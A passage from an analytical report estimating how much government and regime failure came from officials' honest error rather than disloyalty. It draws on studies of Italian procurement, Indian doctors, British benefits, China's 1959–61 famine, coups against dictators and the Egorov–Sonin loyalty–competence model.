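The share of administrative failure that was honest error depends on whether we measure failure by cases, money or harm. Suppose a treasury finds 100 wrong payments in a year. Ninety are slips by well-meaning clerks that cost £10 each, and ten are thefts of £1,000 each. Honest error then accounts for 90 per cent of the cases but only about 8 per cent of the money. If one of the slips stopped a widow's pension for the winter, it may have done more harm than all ten thefts.

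Nobody appears to have compiled a census of government failures by cause for any country or period. Such a census would have to include failures that nobody noticed at the time. Its compiler would also have to infer officials' motives from their conduct, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this is impossible without assumptions about what people want.

Collections of famous failures cannot show how much everyday administrative failure was honest error. In *The Blunders of Our Governments* (2013), the British political scientists Anthony King and Ivor Crewe examine about a dozen costly failures by British governments, including the poll tax, a flat charge on nearly every adult that provoked a riot in London in 1990. They explain well how such failures happen. For example, ministers misjudged how people unlike themselves would behave, and planned policies without consulting the officials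 who would have to carry them out. But King and Crewe chose only blunders, which they define as failures that result largely from the government's own mistakes. The share of failures in their book caused by mistakes would therefore be close to 100 per cent, whatever the share in government generally. Many of the mistakes were also made by ministers themselves, so they were errors by rulers rather than by their delegates.

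Routine work offers better evidence, because many officials do the same task and researchers can compare them.

### What Italian public bodies paid

Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009), in *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending*, studied what Italian public bodies paid for ordinary goods such as paper, desks and laptops. They distinguished active waste, which benefits the official who makes the decision, from passive waste, which does not. Overpaying a supplier in return for a bribe is active waste, while overpaying because of red tape is passive.

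The data came from a survey by the national statistical agency of 6,068 purchases of 21 kinds of goods by 208 public bodies, including ministries, town councils, health centres and universities, according to a follow-up study, *Indirect Savings from Public Procurement Centralization* (Lotti, Muço and colleagues, 2023). The agency recorded the brand, model and delivery terms as well as the price, so researchers could compare similar purchases. Some bodies consistently paid more than others. In the working-paper version of the original study, Prat, Bandiera and Valletti (2008) found that central government paid at least 22 per cent more than semi-autonomous agencies, with local government in between. If every body had paid as little as those at the 10th percentile, they would have saved 21 per cent of their spending, according to a summary by FREE Policy Briefs.

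Bandiera and colleagues used the arrival of a national purchasing agency, Consip, in 2000 to find out why prices differed. Consip agreed a price with a supplier, and for a fixed period any public body could order at that price. These deals began and ended at different times for different goods, so a body sometimes had to buy for itself and sometimes had a choice. Even when the law made Consip compulsory, a body could buy elsewhere by declaring that Consip's product did not meet its needs, and many did. Figures from Lotti and colleagues imply that, when a Consip deal was available, bodies bought elsewhere for about 90 per cent of paper purchases but only about 7 per cent of landline contracts.

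Whether an official buys from Consip gives a clue to his motive. Suppose two offices each pay €130 for a chair that sells elsewhere for €100, and Consip then offers it for €110. In the first office, the supplier shares the extra €30 with the official, who keeps buying from him because Consip pays no bribes. In the second, the official doesn't know how to get a good price. He gains nothing from paying €130, so he orders from Consip and has €20 left for something else.

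Bandiera and colleagues reasoned that the bodies paying the highest prices would avoid Consip if bribes were the main cause, and would use it more if the main cause was passive waste. They concluded from this comparison that passive waste caused most of the differences in price, and estimated that it made up 83 per cent of all waste.

That figure is best read as an upper limit on honest error in these purchases, because passive waste can have several causes. The official may not know how to buy well, which is honest error. He may not care what he pays, which is disloyalty by the substitution test, since an official with the ruler's goals would have telephoned a second supplier. Or the rules may force him to use an expensive procedure, in which case the error is the ruler's. The official's use of Consip does not distinguish these causes. A lazy official might switch to it as readily as an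 incompetent one, because ordering at an agreed price is less work than finding a supplier. If, purely for illustration, the three causes contributed equally, honest error would account for 28 per cent of the waste.

Other features of the data could bias the estimate in either direction. Ministries paid high prices and used Consip more than local bodies did, but Lotti and colleagues point out that ministries were also required to use it for longer. Their greater use may therefore partly reflect obedience to the rule rather than an absence of bribes. Comparing public bodies with one another also misses any overpayment common to all of them, whether from ignorance or corruption. An official can hide a bribe more easily in the price of a motorway than in the price of a desk, so the share of active waste may be higher in large contracts.

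Some of the apparent waste may also have been spending on better goods. Lotti and colleagues estimated the saving from buying through Consip at 37 per cent before accounting for brands and 20 per cent after.

Lotti and colleagues also found a sign that ignorance was part of the problem. After Consip entered a market, the prices paid by bodies that still bought for themselves fell by 22 per cent. Lotti and colleagues think these buyers learned from Consip's published prices what the goods should cost. Suppliers competing with Consip probably did not cause the fall, because it did not seem to depend on whether a Consip deal was available at the time. The fall was largest for complex goods such as laptops and projectors, and among less competent buyers, who had the most to learn.

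A buyer who overpaid because he had no price list made an honest error, unless he was too lazy to look for one. But a published price also makes an inflated bill look suspicious, as Lotti and colleagues acknowledge, so part of the fall in prices may have come from corrupt officials becoming more careful. Bribes are also easiest to hide in purchases of complex goods.

### What doctors know and what they do

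Researchers can't separate inability from indifference without knowing what a delegate could have done if he had tried. In *Money for nothing* (2007), Das and Hammer measured this for doctors in Delhi. They first tested competence by describing imaginary patients to each doctor and asking what he would do. A month later, they measured practice by watching the same doctors treat real patients.

The doctors did much less for their patients than they knew they should. The gap was smaller among private doctors, who earned a fee from each patient, than among public doctors on fixed salaries. Das and Hammer found that private doctors with weak qualifications knew less than better-qualified public doctors but gave better care on average.

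By this report's definition, a large part of this gap is disloyalty. A public doctor who knows which questions to ask a patient with chest pain, but skips them to finish the morning sooner, has put his own ease first. The difference between salaried and fee-earning doctors supports this reading, because a fee gives a doctor a reason to try harder without improving his medical knowledge. But public doctors may also have had longer queues, and even a loyal doctor with sixty people waiting might skip questions so that he can see everyone.

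Ability mattered too. Doctors who knew more also did more, so training could have improved care even if nobody's motives had changed.

A later study by Hammer, Das and Mohpal, *The “Know-Do” gap in primary medical care* (2016), makes it possible to put rough numbers on the two causes. They trained actors to visit doctors in rural Madhya Pradesh, in central India. The actors presented symptoms of asthma or unstable angina, a dangerous heart condition, or described a child at home with diarrhoea. Later, the researchers put the same cases to the same doctors in an interview. For doctors with a standard medical degree, they compared 366 pairs of answers and treatments. "Overtreated" means that the doctor gave the right treatment along with something unnecessary.

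| What the doctor said he would do | Treated correctly | Overtreated | Treated wrongly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat correctly | 25 | 46 | 44 | 115 |
| Overtreat | 42 | 114 | 81 | 237 |
| Treat wrongly | 1 | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Total | 68 | 168 | 130 | 366 |

Doctors gave the actors exactly the right treatment in only 68 of 366 visits. In 171 of the 298 failures (57 per cent), the doctor did worse than his answer in the interview. He either knew the right treatment and did not give it, or would have overtreated the imaginary patient but gave the actor the wrong treatment. In the other 127 failures (43 per cent), he did as well as he had said he would, or slightly better. In most of these, the doctor believed the unnecessary medicine would help. Hammer and colleagues call such doctors "misinformed", and wonder how medical schools could have left anyone thinking that antibiotics help with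 asthma.

If every doctor who fell short of his own knowledge was disloyal, honest error accounts for 43 per cent of the failures. That share is probably too low, because chance also affects a doctor's performance on a given day. In 51 of the 366 pairs, the doctor did better with the actor than in the interview, which disloyalty to the patient cannot explain. If chance made doctors do worse just as often, about 51 of the 171 shortfalls would have nothing to do with motive. Disloyalty would then account for about 120 failures, and the share due to honest error would rise to about 60 per cent.

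The interview is also an easier test than a consultation, because the interviewer has the doctor's full attention and has told him that the case is worth thinking about. A patient with a cough may be one of thirty that day, and a well-meaning doctor may not notice that this case is different.

It is less clear whom these doctors were serving, because the table includes both public doctors, who are delegates of the state, and private doctors, who work for their patients. Some private doctors may have profited by selling medicines that they knew the patient did not need. Hammer and colleagues considered this explanation for doctors who knew the right treatment but overtreated. They found little difference between the public and private sectors, so profit does not look like the main cause.

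### Mistakes in British benefit payments

The British government estimates each year how much it pays out wrongly in benefits, and why. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) covers the year to March 2026, when the department spent £308.6 billion. It overpaid £9.9 billion and underpaid £1.2 billion. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) divides the overpayments into £6.8 billion of fraud by claimants, £2.0 billion of honest mistakes by claimants and £1.1 billion of official error. All the underpayments were official error.

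Only official error concerns delegates, because claimants act for themselves, not the state. Official error occurs when an official fails to act, acts late or assesses a claim wrongly, and nobody outside the department contributed to the mistake.

Official error came to £2.3 billion, or 21 per cent of everything the department paid wrongly. Counting only overpayments would reduce its share to 11 per cent. If the original total also included the £3.7 billion that claimants missed out on through their own mistakes, such as not reporting that an illness had got worse, the share would be 16 per cent.

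The share due to official error also varies between benefits. For the State Pension, official error accounts for £450 million of the £620 million paid wrongly, or 73 per cent. For Universal Credit, which tops up low incomes, it accounts for about 14 per cent. The State Pension depends mostly on a person's age and on records that the government keeps, so claimants have less opportunity to make mistakes and officials make a larger share of them. Universal Credit depends on earnings, savings and living arrangements that claimants have to report.

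The department pays the wrong State Pension to 7 people in 100, but the errors amount to only about 0.4 per cent of the money. Some of these errors come from old records. Between 1978 and 2010, a scheme protected the pensions of people who stayed at home to care for others, but some of their national insurance records still lack those years. A clerk who applies the law correctly to such a record will pay too little, and examining his thinking would not reveal the error.

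However, official error includes both honest mistakes, such as a clerk misreading the rules, and shirking, such as a clerk leaving a file in a drawer because he wants to go home. The department does not break down the £2.3 billion by motive.

The total may also leave out some failures by staff. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026), the official error estimates exclude cases where staff could have prevented a claimant's mistake but did not act. The department also sometimes blames claimants for failing to declare income from another benefit, although its own records show what it is paying them. The National Audit Office has objected to this for years and thinks these cases should count as official errors. Failing to take account of income from other benefits led to £62 million of overpayments in the latest year, so counting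 them would make little difference to the total.

The line between fraud and claimants' honest mistakes is uncertain too. In its review of 13,043 claims, the department needed only to suspect dishonest intent to classify an overpayment as fraud. If a claimant stops responding to a review, that can be enough.

An official who shares all the ruler's goals can still believe a false statement, so verifying officials' goals would not recover much of the £6.8 billion that claimants obtained by fraud. Such an official might check claims more carefully than a lazy colleague, but checking costs money and delays honest claims. The National Audit Office now thinks it is not feasible to reduce fraud and error below 1 per cent of spending without redesigning the benefits or introducing much more expensive controls. The ruler has therefore accepted some of the remaining loss in exchange for a cheaper and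 faster system.

### Colonial governors and their patrons

All of these figures come from the last three decades. Records of past governments rarely let us calculate what share of failures was honest error, but they can sometimes show that motive mattered. *The Costs of Patronage* (Xu 2018) studies the governors of British colonies between 1854 and 1966. Until 1930, the Secretary of State for the Colonies, a minister in London, could appoint and promote governors largely as he liked.

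Xu identified governors who had a social connection to the minister, such as a shared ancestor, school or university. Under patronage, connected governors were more likely to receive colonies with higher salaries. They also granted more tax exemptions, raised less revenue and invested less. These differences disappeared after the government abolished patronage appointments.

Xu compared the same governor's results with and without a connection to the minister in office. This was possible because ministers changed while governors stayed in service, so a governor who had been at school with one minister might be a stranger to the next. Differences in ability between governors therefore could not explain the change in results. They might have done so if ministers had been promoting incompetent friends, in which case the losses would have come from favouritism in London and poor judgment in the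 colonies.

If a governor raised more revenue after a minister who was his friend left office, he had evidently been able to do so before, so the earlier shortfall looks like disloyalty. But the friendship might have affected more than the governor's effort. The minister may have trusted his friend's excuses, or told him privately that revenue did not matter very much. If the minister told him that, the governor was doing what his superior wanted, and it was the minister who had failed the government above him.

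Xu's study compared connected governors with unconnected ones, so it does not show what share of failure was honest error. Even if patronage explained the whole difference between the two groups, the unconnected governors also made mistakes, and the study does not measure how much they lost through stale information, misread instructions and poor judgment.

### Unfinished schools in Ghana

A project can fail even when no delegate is corrupt or mistaken. Williams (2017), in *The Political Economy of Unfinished Development Projects*, assembled a database of more than 14,000 small projects by local governments in Ghana, such as schools and latrines. He estimated that about a third of the projects they started were never completed. These unfinished projects consumed nearly a fifth of local government investment.

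Williams found that the pattern of unfinished projects fit a theory in which local politicians cannot commit to a plan. It did not fit the explanations that contractors or politicians stole the money, or that politicians began projects to win votes in favoured places and then lost interest.

Suppose a council represents three villages, each of which wants a school that takes two years' budget to build. In the first year, the councillors for villages A and B vote to start a school in A, agreeing that B will be next. In the second year, the councillor for C proposes starting the school in B straight away, if C can follow. The councillor for B agrees because his village would get its school sooner, and the school in A is left without a roof. A year later, the same thing can happen to B. All three villages would be better off with a rule that the council must finish one school before starting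 another, but the majority that made the rule could also suspend it.

Each councillor knows what he is doing, so this is not honest error. Whether it is disloyalty depends on who the ruler is. If the ruler is his own village, he serves it faithfully at every vote, and checking his goals would confirm that. The district as a whole is worse off, and if all three councillors cared about it equally, they would finish the first school. But the district has no settled wishes apart from those of its villages, so nobody could verify a councillor's loyalty to the district until the villages had agreed on an order of building and a way to keep to it.

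The closest term for this failure is ruler's error, where the ruler is a council whose majority keeps changing. Williams found that fiscal institutions could raise completion rates by limiting the effects of these changing choices. A single ruler with a fixed plan would not have this problem, but a party committee might.

### The estimates compared

The percentages in the table measure different things, so averaging them would not produce a general share of honest error.

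| Study | Setting | What was counted | Share | Which way it is likely to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandiera and colleagues | Italian public bodies buying standard goods, to 2005 | Money overpaid compared with thriftier bodies | 83% passive waste | Too high for honest error, because it includes indifference and red tape; large contracts may also involve more bribery |
| Das and Hammer | Doctors in Delhi | Gap between knowledge and practice | None | May exaggerate disloyalty if busy doctors had good reason to hurry |
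| Hammer and colleagues | Qualified doctors in rural Madhya Pradesh | Visits without exactly the right treatment | 43% no worse than the doctor's own answer | Probably too low for honest error, because chance and distraction count as disloyalty |
| Department for Work and Pensions | British benefits, year to March 2026 | Money overpaid or underpaid | 21% official error | Too high for honest error by officials if some were idle; too low if staff should have caught more of the claimants' mistakes |
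| Xu | British colonial governors, 1854–1966 | Revenue, tax exemptions and investment | None | May exaggerate disloyalty if connected governors also had different instructions |
| Williams | Local governments in Ghana | Projects started but never completed | About one third unfinished, mostly through neither corruption nor error | Would look like disloyalty to anyone who treated the district as the ruler |
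| King and Crewe | British governments | Selected blunders | None possible | Exaggerates error, because the definition of a blunder requires it |

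## Which kind of failure caused disasters and lost power

Suppose a regime suffers 1,000 failures a year, 990 from mistakes by loyal delegates and ten from disloyalty. Each mistake has one chance in a million of bringing the regime down. Each disloyal act has one chance in a thousand, because a few disloyal delegates are plotters who look for the weak point. The yearly risk of collapse is then about 0.1 per cent from mistakes and 1 per cent from disloyalty. Disloyalty causes 1 per cent of the failures but 91 per cent of the collapses. A ruler therefore cannot use a figure like the 83 per cent of Italian overspending that was passive waste to decide which kind of failure to fear most.

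A regime with these invented risks would last 91 years on average. If the ruler could make every delegate loyal, the average would rise to about 1,010 years, but the regime's chance of surviving for 10,000 years would still be about one in 20,000. The calculation ignores any disaster that leaves the ruler in office, however many people it kills.

### Fixed quotas in China's famine

China's famine of 1959–61 killed an estimated 16.5 to 45 million people, and the Communist Party stayed in power throughout. The famine came during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise rapidly, which put peasants into communes and moved many from the fields to furnaces and building sites. In 1959 food production per head fell by about 15 per cent, yet the state took a larger share of the grain than it had the year before. Most scholars agree that the larger share turned a poor harvest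 into a catastrophe, but they disagree about why the state took it.

Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, estimate that the countryside kept enough of the 1959 harvest to give everyone there 2,329 calories a day, nearly three times the 804 an average person needed to survive. Millions could therefore starve only if some places kept far less than others. Surprisingly, death rates were higher in provinces that grew more food per head, a pattern that appeared in no other period they studied.

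Meng and colleagues' main data cover 19 provinces with 77 per cent of the population. Because officials at the time exaggerated harvests, the researchers estimated each province's output from its weather, soil, land area and rural population. They also used the 1990 census to compare counties within provinces, since a county hit hard by the famine has few survivors born in those years. Counties with better conditions for growing grain had fewer such survivors.

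They blame the quotas. Before each harvest, the central government decided how much grain every province had to deliver, aiming to take everything beyond what the villagers needed for food and seed. Checking a harvest often took more than a year, so the government worked from figures at least two years old. Their example has two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of food. In one year out of five, every harvest falls by 20 per cent. The government sets fixed quotas that would give everyone equal shares on average.

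| | Normal harvest | Bad harvest | Quota | Left in a normal year | Left in a bad year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 250 | 200 | 106 | 144 | 94 |
| Region B | 170 | 136 | 29 | 141 | 107 |
| City | 0 | 0 | receives 134 | 134 | 134 |

In the bad year the country has 336 tons for people who need 300, but region A, which grows the most, goes hungry. Its harvest fell by more tons than region B's, and the quota was not adjusted for this.

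To estimate how many deaths this caused, Meng and colleagues worked out what the government would have expected each province to produce. They took output per head from two years earlier, *P*<sub>t−2</sub>, and applied the average growth rate of the preceding years, *g*, twice:

expected output = (1 + *g*)² *P*<sub>t−2</sub>

Subtracting actual output gives the "production gap". Between 1954 and 1964, death rates generally rose with the gap where it was positive, but hardly varied among provinces where it was zero or negative. Meng and colleagues then compared the deaths their model predicts from the real gaps with the deaths it predicts if every gap had been zero. The difference was 43 per cent of the famine's excess deaths. It fell to 32 per cent when they adjusted for how zealously each province pursued the Great Leap, and returned to 43 per cent when they also adjusted for the year. They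 call this calculation crude. It also includes deaths from late relief, because a government that learns late of a failed harvest sends grain back late.

This looks like a vast case of stale information. Even if every official between Beijing and the village had shared the leadership's goals exactly, the quota would still have been based on an old harvest. But village leaders could see how little grain they had. Meng and colleagues cite accounts that some delivered it anyway, both because they trusted the new government to feed them if they ran out and because they feared punishment. A village leader who acted on that trust made an honest error, but one who kept quiet about the shortage out of fear was disloyal if the leadership would have wanted to know.

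The leadership also erred by trying to take almost the whole surplus based on old figures. After the famine it kept the quota system but took much less, and China had no more famines. The system was rigid partly because of bad roads and too few clerks, but also because fixed quotas gave local officials less reason to lie about the harvest, so a government that could verify their goals might have risked using more recent reports.

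### Ambitious officials

Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, put more weight on ambition. Alternate members of the party's Central Committee could attend its meetings but not vote, and promotion to full membership brought much greater privileges, status and power. A provincial leader who was still an alternate therefore had more reason to impress Beijing with deliveries of grain. Provinces under alternates had an excess procurement ratio about 3 per cent higher than those under full members, and about 1.11 more excess deaths per thousand people. Kung and Chen calculated that political rank alone could explain 16.83 per cent of the excess death rate.

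That figure is now doubtful. The editors of the American Political Science Review (2023), which published the article, warned in a notice under the same title that errors may make its core findings unreliable. The possible errors include wrongly compiled indicators, and nobody can check them fully because the original data are unavailable.

A later article, *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014), compared the leaders ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate members. These leaders should have been alike in most respects except what they stood to gain. The article found that the difference in procurement between the two groups was about three times as large near the line as it was overall. This is a better design, but China had only about two dozen provinces, so few of their leaders can have been near the line.

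Meng and colleagues tested for the effect of politics using five other measures, including steel production, attendance at communal dining halls and the size of the 1957 purge. They combined these into one index and found that it had almost no relation to death rates during the famine after accounting for each province's productivity. But none of the five measured a leader's rank, so this does not directly test Kung and Chen's explanation.

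Suppose a provincial secretary sends 10,000 extra tons of grain to Beijing to win promotion, and villagers starve. If the leadership wanted those villagers fed, he was disloyal, and checking his goals would have exposed him. Kung supports this interpretation when he calls the dictator's policies well-intended. But if the leadership cared more about the grain than about the villagers, a secretary who shared its goals would have sent just as much. The comparison between full members and alternates also misses any excess grain that both ranks sent, whether from ambition or because they believed the inflated harvest reports.

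### Mao's own decisions

In July 1959, at a party meeting in Lushan, the defence minister Peng Dehuai wrote Mao a letter criticising the Great Leap. Mao rejected the warning, circulated the letter, accused Peng of leading a clique against the party, and soon replaced him. That autumn the state took its disastrous share of the harvest. Meng and colleagues think the state might have taken less grain, and fewer people might have died, if the leaders had believed Peng. Mao had also cut the meetings of the Standing Committee, the seven or so men who made almost every decision about grain, from twice a week to six times a year.

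The leadership chose to export grain in exchange for industrial equipment, and by one estimate the rise in exports between 1957 and 1959 explains 12 per cent of the excess deaths. It didn't respond systematically to the famine until the summer of 1960, after much of the dying was over. It sent large amounts of grain to the countryside only in 1961, using up 30 million tons of reserves.

A percentage for Mao's decisions as a whole would be much harder to estimate. Researchers can compare provinces with large and small production gaps, or with leaders of different ranks, but they can't compare provinces with and without Mao because he led the whole country.

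Subtracting the percentages for the other causes does not give Mao's share of the deaths. If a famine needs both a bad harvest and a fixed quota, preventing either would save everyone, so each could be blamed for all the deaths. Mao's policies helped to cause the bad harvest, his government set the quotas, and he had a large say in which officials were promoted.

Giving the delegates Mao's goals would not have changed what he ordered. Whether his orders were errors depends on what he wanted. Meng and colleagues allow that party leaders may honestly have expected production to keep growing. In that case Mao made a ruler's error, and made it worse by treating an accurate report as an attack. The historian Frank Dikötter quotes him as telling a March 1959 meeting that it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Critics reply that Mao was talking about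 cancelling industrial projects, not about people. If he knowingly accepted the deaths, his delegates had not failed him, and delegates verified to share his goals would have carried out the same policy.

### How dictators lose office

Dictators seldom lose power to the people who suffer under their rule. Svolik (2012), in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, counted 303 dictators who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders, such as ministers and army officers, removed 205 of them (68 per cent) in coups. Popular uprisings removed 32, public pressure for democracy 30, assassins 20 and foreign powers 16. The count excludes dictators who died naturally in office or left according to the rules.

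A delegate who fully shared the dictator's goals would almost never join a coup against him. If coups stopped and the other dangers stayed the same, dictators would lose office in these ways about a third as often. An army that was certain to obey would probably defeat many uprisings too. If it defeated all of them and resisted all public pressure for democracy, the only remaining threats would be assassins and foreign powers, which account for about one in eight of these removals.

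The other dangers might change, however. Officers often overthrow a ruler after he has lost a war or ruined the economy. If nobody inside the regime could remove him, his bad policies might continue until a crowd or a neighbouring state overthrew him. Such coups by officers are disloyal, but better policies could also have prevented them.

Coups' share of leaders' removals depends on the definitions and the period. The dissertation *Leadership Transitions and Survival* reports that in one dataset coups account for more than half of about 145 irregular exits between 1945 and 2015. Another dataset lists 245 removals by coup between 1950 and 2024. Coups' share has also fallen since the Cold War. Lawfare's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* attributes some of this fall to the decline of military regimes, which made up 38 per cent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 and later less than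 10 per cent.

A leader can lose power without the regime losing it. In 1964 Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues forced him out of the Soviet leadership, and the Communist Party ruled for another 27 years. They were disloyal to Khrushchev, but if the party is counted as the ruler, they may have been serving it well, as Schabowski thought he was when he helped to remove Honecker. If the party's delegates had all been verified as loyal to one man, the party would have lost its means of replacing him.

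### An Lushan

Some disloyal delegates do threaten the whole regime. In 755 the general An Lushan commanded about 180,000 soldiers on the north-eastern frontier of Tang China, more than a third of the empire's frontier troops. Emperor Xuanzong had put him in charge of three frontier commands at the same time. The chief minister, Yang Guozhong, warned that An would rebel and predicted that he would refuse a summons to court. When the emperor summoned him, An came, early in 754, and Xuanzong took this as proof of An's loyalty.

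In December 755 An marched south, claiming that the emperor had secretly ordered him to punish Yang. He took Luoyang, the second capital, in about a month, and soon declared himself emperor. In the summer of 756 Xuanzong fled the main capital, Chang'an, and his son took the throne in his absence. An's son had a servant murder him in 757, but the war went on until 763. The dynasty lasted until 907 but never fully regained control of its provinces. The registered population fell from about 53 million to about 17 million, but much of that fall occurred because the state could no longer count its subjects, so nobody knows how many died.

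An would not have revolted if he had wanted what Xuanzong wanted. The emperor tested An's conduct, and An passed. Checking his goals could have worked better, but the emperor might have had to do it repeatedly. Some historians think An decided to rebel only when Yang's hostility made him fear for his life, in which case an examiner in 754 might have found a loyal general.

Some of what went wrong afterwards was due to the emperor's error rather than disloyalty. The capital, Chang'an, lay behind the Tong Pass, where another general, Geshu Han, wanted to stay on the defensive. At Yang's urging, Xuanzong ordered him to attack. Geshu Han protested but obeyed, and he lost his army. The capital fell within days. Xuanzong's error led to the loss of the capital only because a rebel army was waiting on the other side of the pass.

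### Conquests that nobody ordered

An Lushan wanted the throne, but many delegates who exceeded their orders said they did it for the ruler's good. Nicholas Anderson's *Inadvertent Expansion* (2025) covers 258 cases since 1816 in which a great power gained territory. In nearly a quarter of them, people on the frontier planned and carried out the seizure without authorisation, and the capital accepted it afterwards.

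One of them was Charles Napier, a major general serving the British East India Company, who conquered Sind, in what is now Pakistan, in 1843. "We have no right to seize Scinde; yet we shall do so," he wrote in his journal, and he predicted that the result would be advantageous, useful and humane. The prime minister, Robert Peel, privately called the affair disgraceful, and the Company's directors wanted to give the territory back. But the government kept it. William Gladstone, then in the cabinet, later recalled that ministers thought keeping Sind would do less harm than abandoning it.

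Anderson treats such cases as principal-agent problems, but they can come from honest error as well as disloyalty. Napier may have cared more about expanding the empire than London did, which would make him disloyal like the governor who hanged rioters when he knew the ruler would prefer fines. Or he may honestly have believed that Peel would agree if he saw the rulers of Sind for himself. He may also have wanted glory and prize money. His journal fits all of these motives, and he may have had more than one.

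A ruler's decision to keep a conquest does not prove that the ruler wanted it beforehand. Anderson shows that the seizure itself changes the choice. The resources for the conquest have already been spent, the public sides with its soldiers, and withdrawal would look humiliating. The risk of a wider conflict matters most to the decision. After a French officer seized Tonkin, in northern Vietnam, on his own initiative, France handed it back in 1873–74 because it feared how Germany and Britain would react. When another officer did the same a decade later, French leaders saw little danger and kept it, but they were wrong and found themselves at war with China.

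Anderson finds that a conquest was significantly more likely to be unauthorised if the territory had no telegraph link, even after adjusting for its distance from the capital and the passage of time. This does not show whether the generals responsible were disloyal or mistaken, because a telegraph would have let the capital stop an ambitious general and would also have let a loyal one ask what the government wanted. The 258 cases also include only territory that a great power kept, so they cannot show how often delegates attempted unauthorised conquests. They leave out Fiume, for example, a port that the Italian poet Gabriele D'Annunzio seized in 1919 against direct orders and with help from much of the army, because Rome rejected the conquest.

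Zealous delegates can also cause rulers to lose power. In September 1931 Japan's Kwantung Army invaded Manchuria without permission from Tokyo. The crisis brought down one prime minister, and naval officers murdered the next in May 1932. Many of the officers who defied the government believed that they served the emperor better than his ministers did. They would have passed a test of devotion to Japan, so an examiner would have had to test their willingness to obey the cabinet to detect the problem.

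### Who was called a traitor

The people who labeled these delegates often had a stake in which label they used. After China's famine, the government publicly blamed bad weather and corrupt bureaucrats, and let peasants punish their local leaders. The official histories call An Lushan, who lost, a rebel. Li Yuan was also a general who turned his army against the ruling dynasty, in 617, but he won and founded the Tang, so the histories call him an emperor.

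This bias matters less for Svolik's count than for most of the evidence, because it is usually clear that insiders removed a dictator even if they lied about why. It is therefore fairly certain that insiders have been the greatest danger to dictators in office, and that reading the insiders' goals would have removed most of that danger. The evidence on disasters that leave the ruler in place is much thinner. Perhaps a third or more of the deaths in China's famine fit an explanation that requires no disloyal delegate, but one famine cannot show how often other disasters came from disloyalty and how often from mistakes.

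Honest error has ended regimes as well. In July 1870 Napoleon III of France went to war with Prussia after his war minister, Edmond Leboeuf, had promised that the army was ready, but it was badly unprepared. Marshal François Bazaine let the Prussians trap his army in the fortress of Metz. The emperor accompanied the force that marched to relieve Bazaine, which surrendered at Sedan on 2 September. Two days later, politicians in Paris proclaimed a republic.

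When Bazaine surrendered too, in October, Léon Gambetta of the new government announced that Bazaine had betrayed France. A court martial sentenced him to death in 1873, but the president commuted the sentence. Bazaine had negotiated with the Prussians, perhaps hoping for a political role, but historians generally blame the loss of his army more on indecision than on treason. Nobody made a comparable charge against Leboeuf, who wanted to win the war and seems to have believed what he said about the army.

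## How suspicion of disloyalty produces honest error

After Bazaine's death sentence, French generals knew that a court could treat them as traitors for losing an army, even if they had betrayed no one. A ruler who cannot tell traitors from bunglers has to guard against both, and some of his precautions make loyal delegates more likely to fail. He may appoint people too dull to plot. Officials who expect blame may hide bad news, so their loyal colleagues act on false figures. If the ruler punishes honest failure as treason, he teaches other delegates to protect themselves instead of using their judgment.

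If verifying the delegates' goals ended the suspicion, it should therefore also reduce honest error. That reduction is part of the total effect of the delegates' goals, not the direct effect.

### Choosing ministers who cannot judge a plot

In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), the economists Egorov and Sonin explain why a dictator might prefer a mediocre minister. The political scientist Gehlbach calls theirs the first model of the loyalty–competence trade-off in autocracies, meaning that a ruler can get more of one quality only by accepting less of the other. The trade-off arises because a competent minister is better at telling which plots will succeed. A simplified version of the model runs as follows:

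1. The ruler appoints a minister, the vizier. The vizier's competence is *q*, the probability that he judges correctly whether a plotter is strong or weak.
2. A plotter asks the vizier to join him. With the vizier's help, a strong plotter will overthrow the ruler, but a weak one will fail.
3. If the vizier joins and the plot succeeds, he gains *G*. If it fails, the ruler punishes him and he loses *L*. If he refuses, he gains and loses nothing.
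4. The vizier cares only about himself, so he joins when he expects to gain by it.

If a share *p* of plotters are strong, a vizier who judges a plotter to be strong will join him when

*pqG* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*L*.

Suppose that three plotters in ten are strong, and that *G* and *L* are both 10. A vizier who cannot tell strong plotters from weak ones would lose 4 on average by joining, so he stays loyal. But a vizier whose *q* exceeds 0.7 gains on average by joining the plotters who look strong. With a *q* of 0.9, he would join about a third of the plotters who approached him, and 27 per cent of all approaches would end in the ruler's overthrow. The ruler is safe only with a vizier who is right at most 70 per cent of the time. If four plotters in ten were strong, that limit would fall to 60 per cent, so weaker rulers have to accept less able ministers.

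Harsher punishment helps up to a point. Tripling *L* to 30 raises the limit from 70 to 87.5 per cent, which still excludes the vizier with *q* = 0.9. No punishment would deter a vizier who was always right, because he would join only plots that succeed, and a fallen ruler cannot punish him.

A vizier who shared the ruler's goals would refuse every plotter, however well he could judge them. The ruler could then appoint the ablest person available, and the vizier's other decisions should improve too.

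Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, explains the same preference by how subordinates could expect to fare under a different ruler. The next ruler would probably have a use for a capable finance minister, but an incompetent minister would lose everything if his patron fell, so he has more reason to keep his patron in power. In a later model, Egorov and Sonin add repression, which makes a ruler safer but also gives him more to lose if he falls. The ruler then cares even more about loyalty and less about competence, and his decisions get worse.

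Sonin himself called the original a "toy model" in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), and warned that such models are often impractical for precise estimates. The model also assumes that the people who judge plots well are the same people who govern well, but a ruler could safely appoint a brilliant engineer who was hopeless at intrigue.

### Armies organised against coups

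In *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, Talmadge (2016) looked for this trade-off in the armies of North and South Vietnam between 1954 and 1975. Both states were poor, rural, authoritarian and newly independent from France, and politicians interfered heavily in both armies. But the North's single-party regime had almost no reason to fear a coup, while the South's leaders had plenty.

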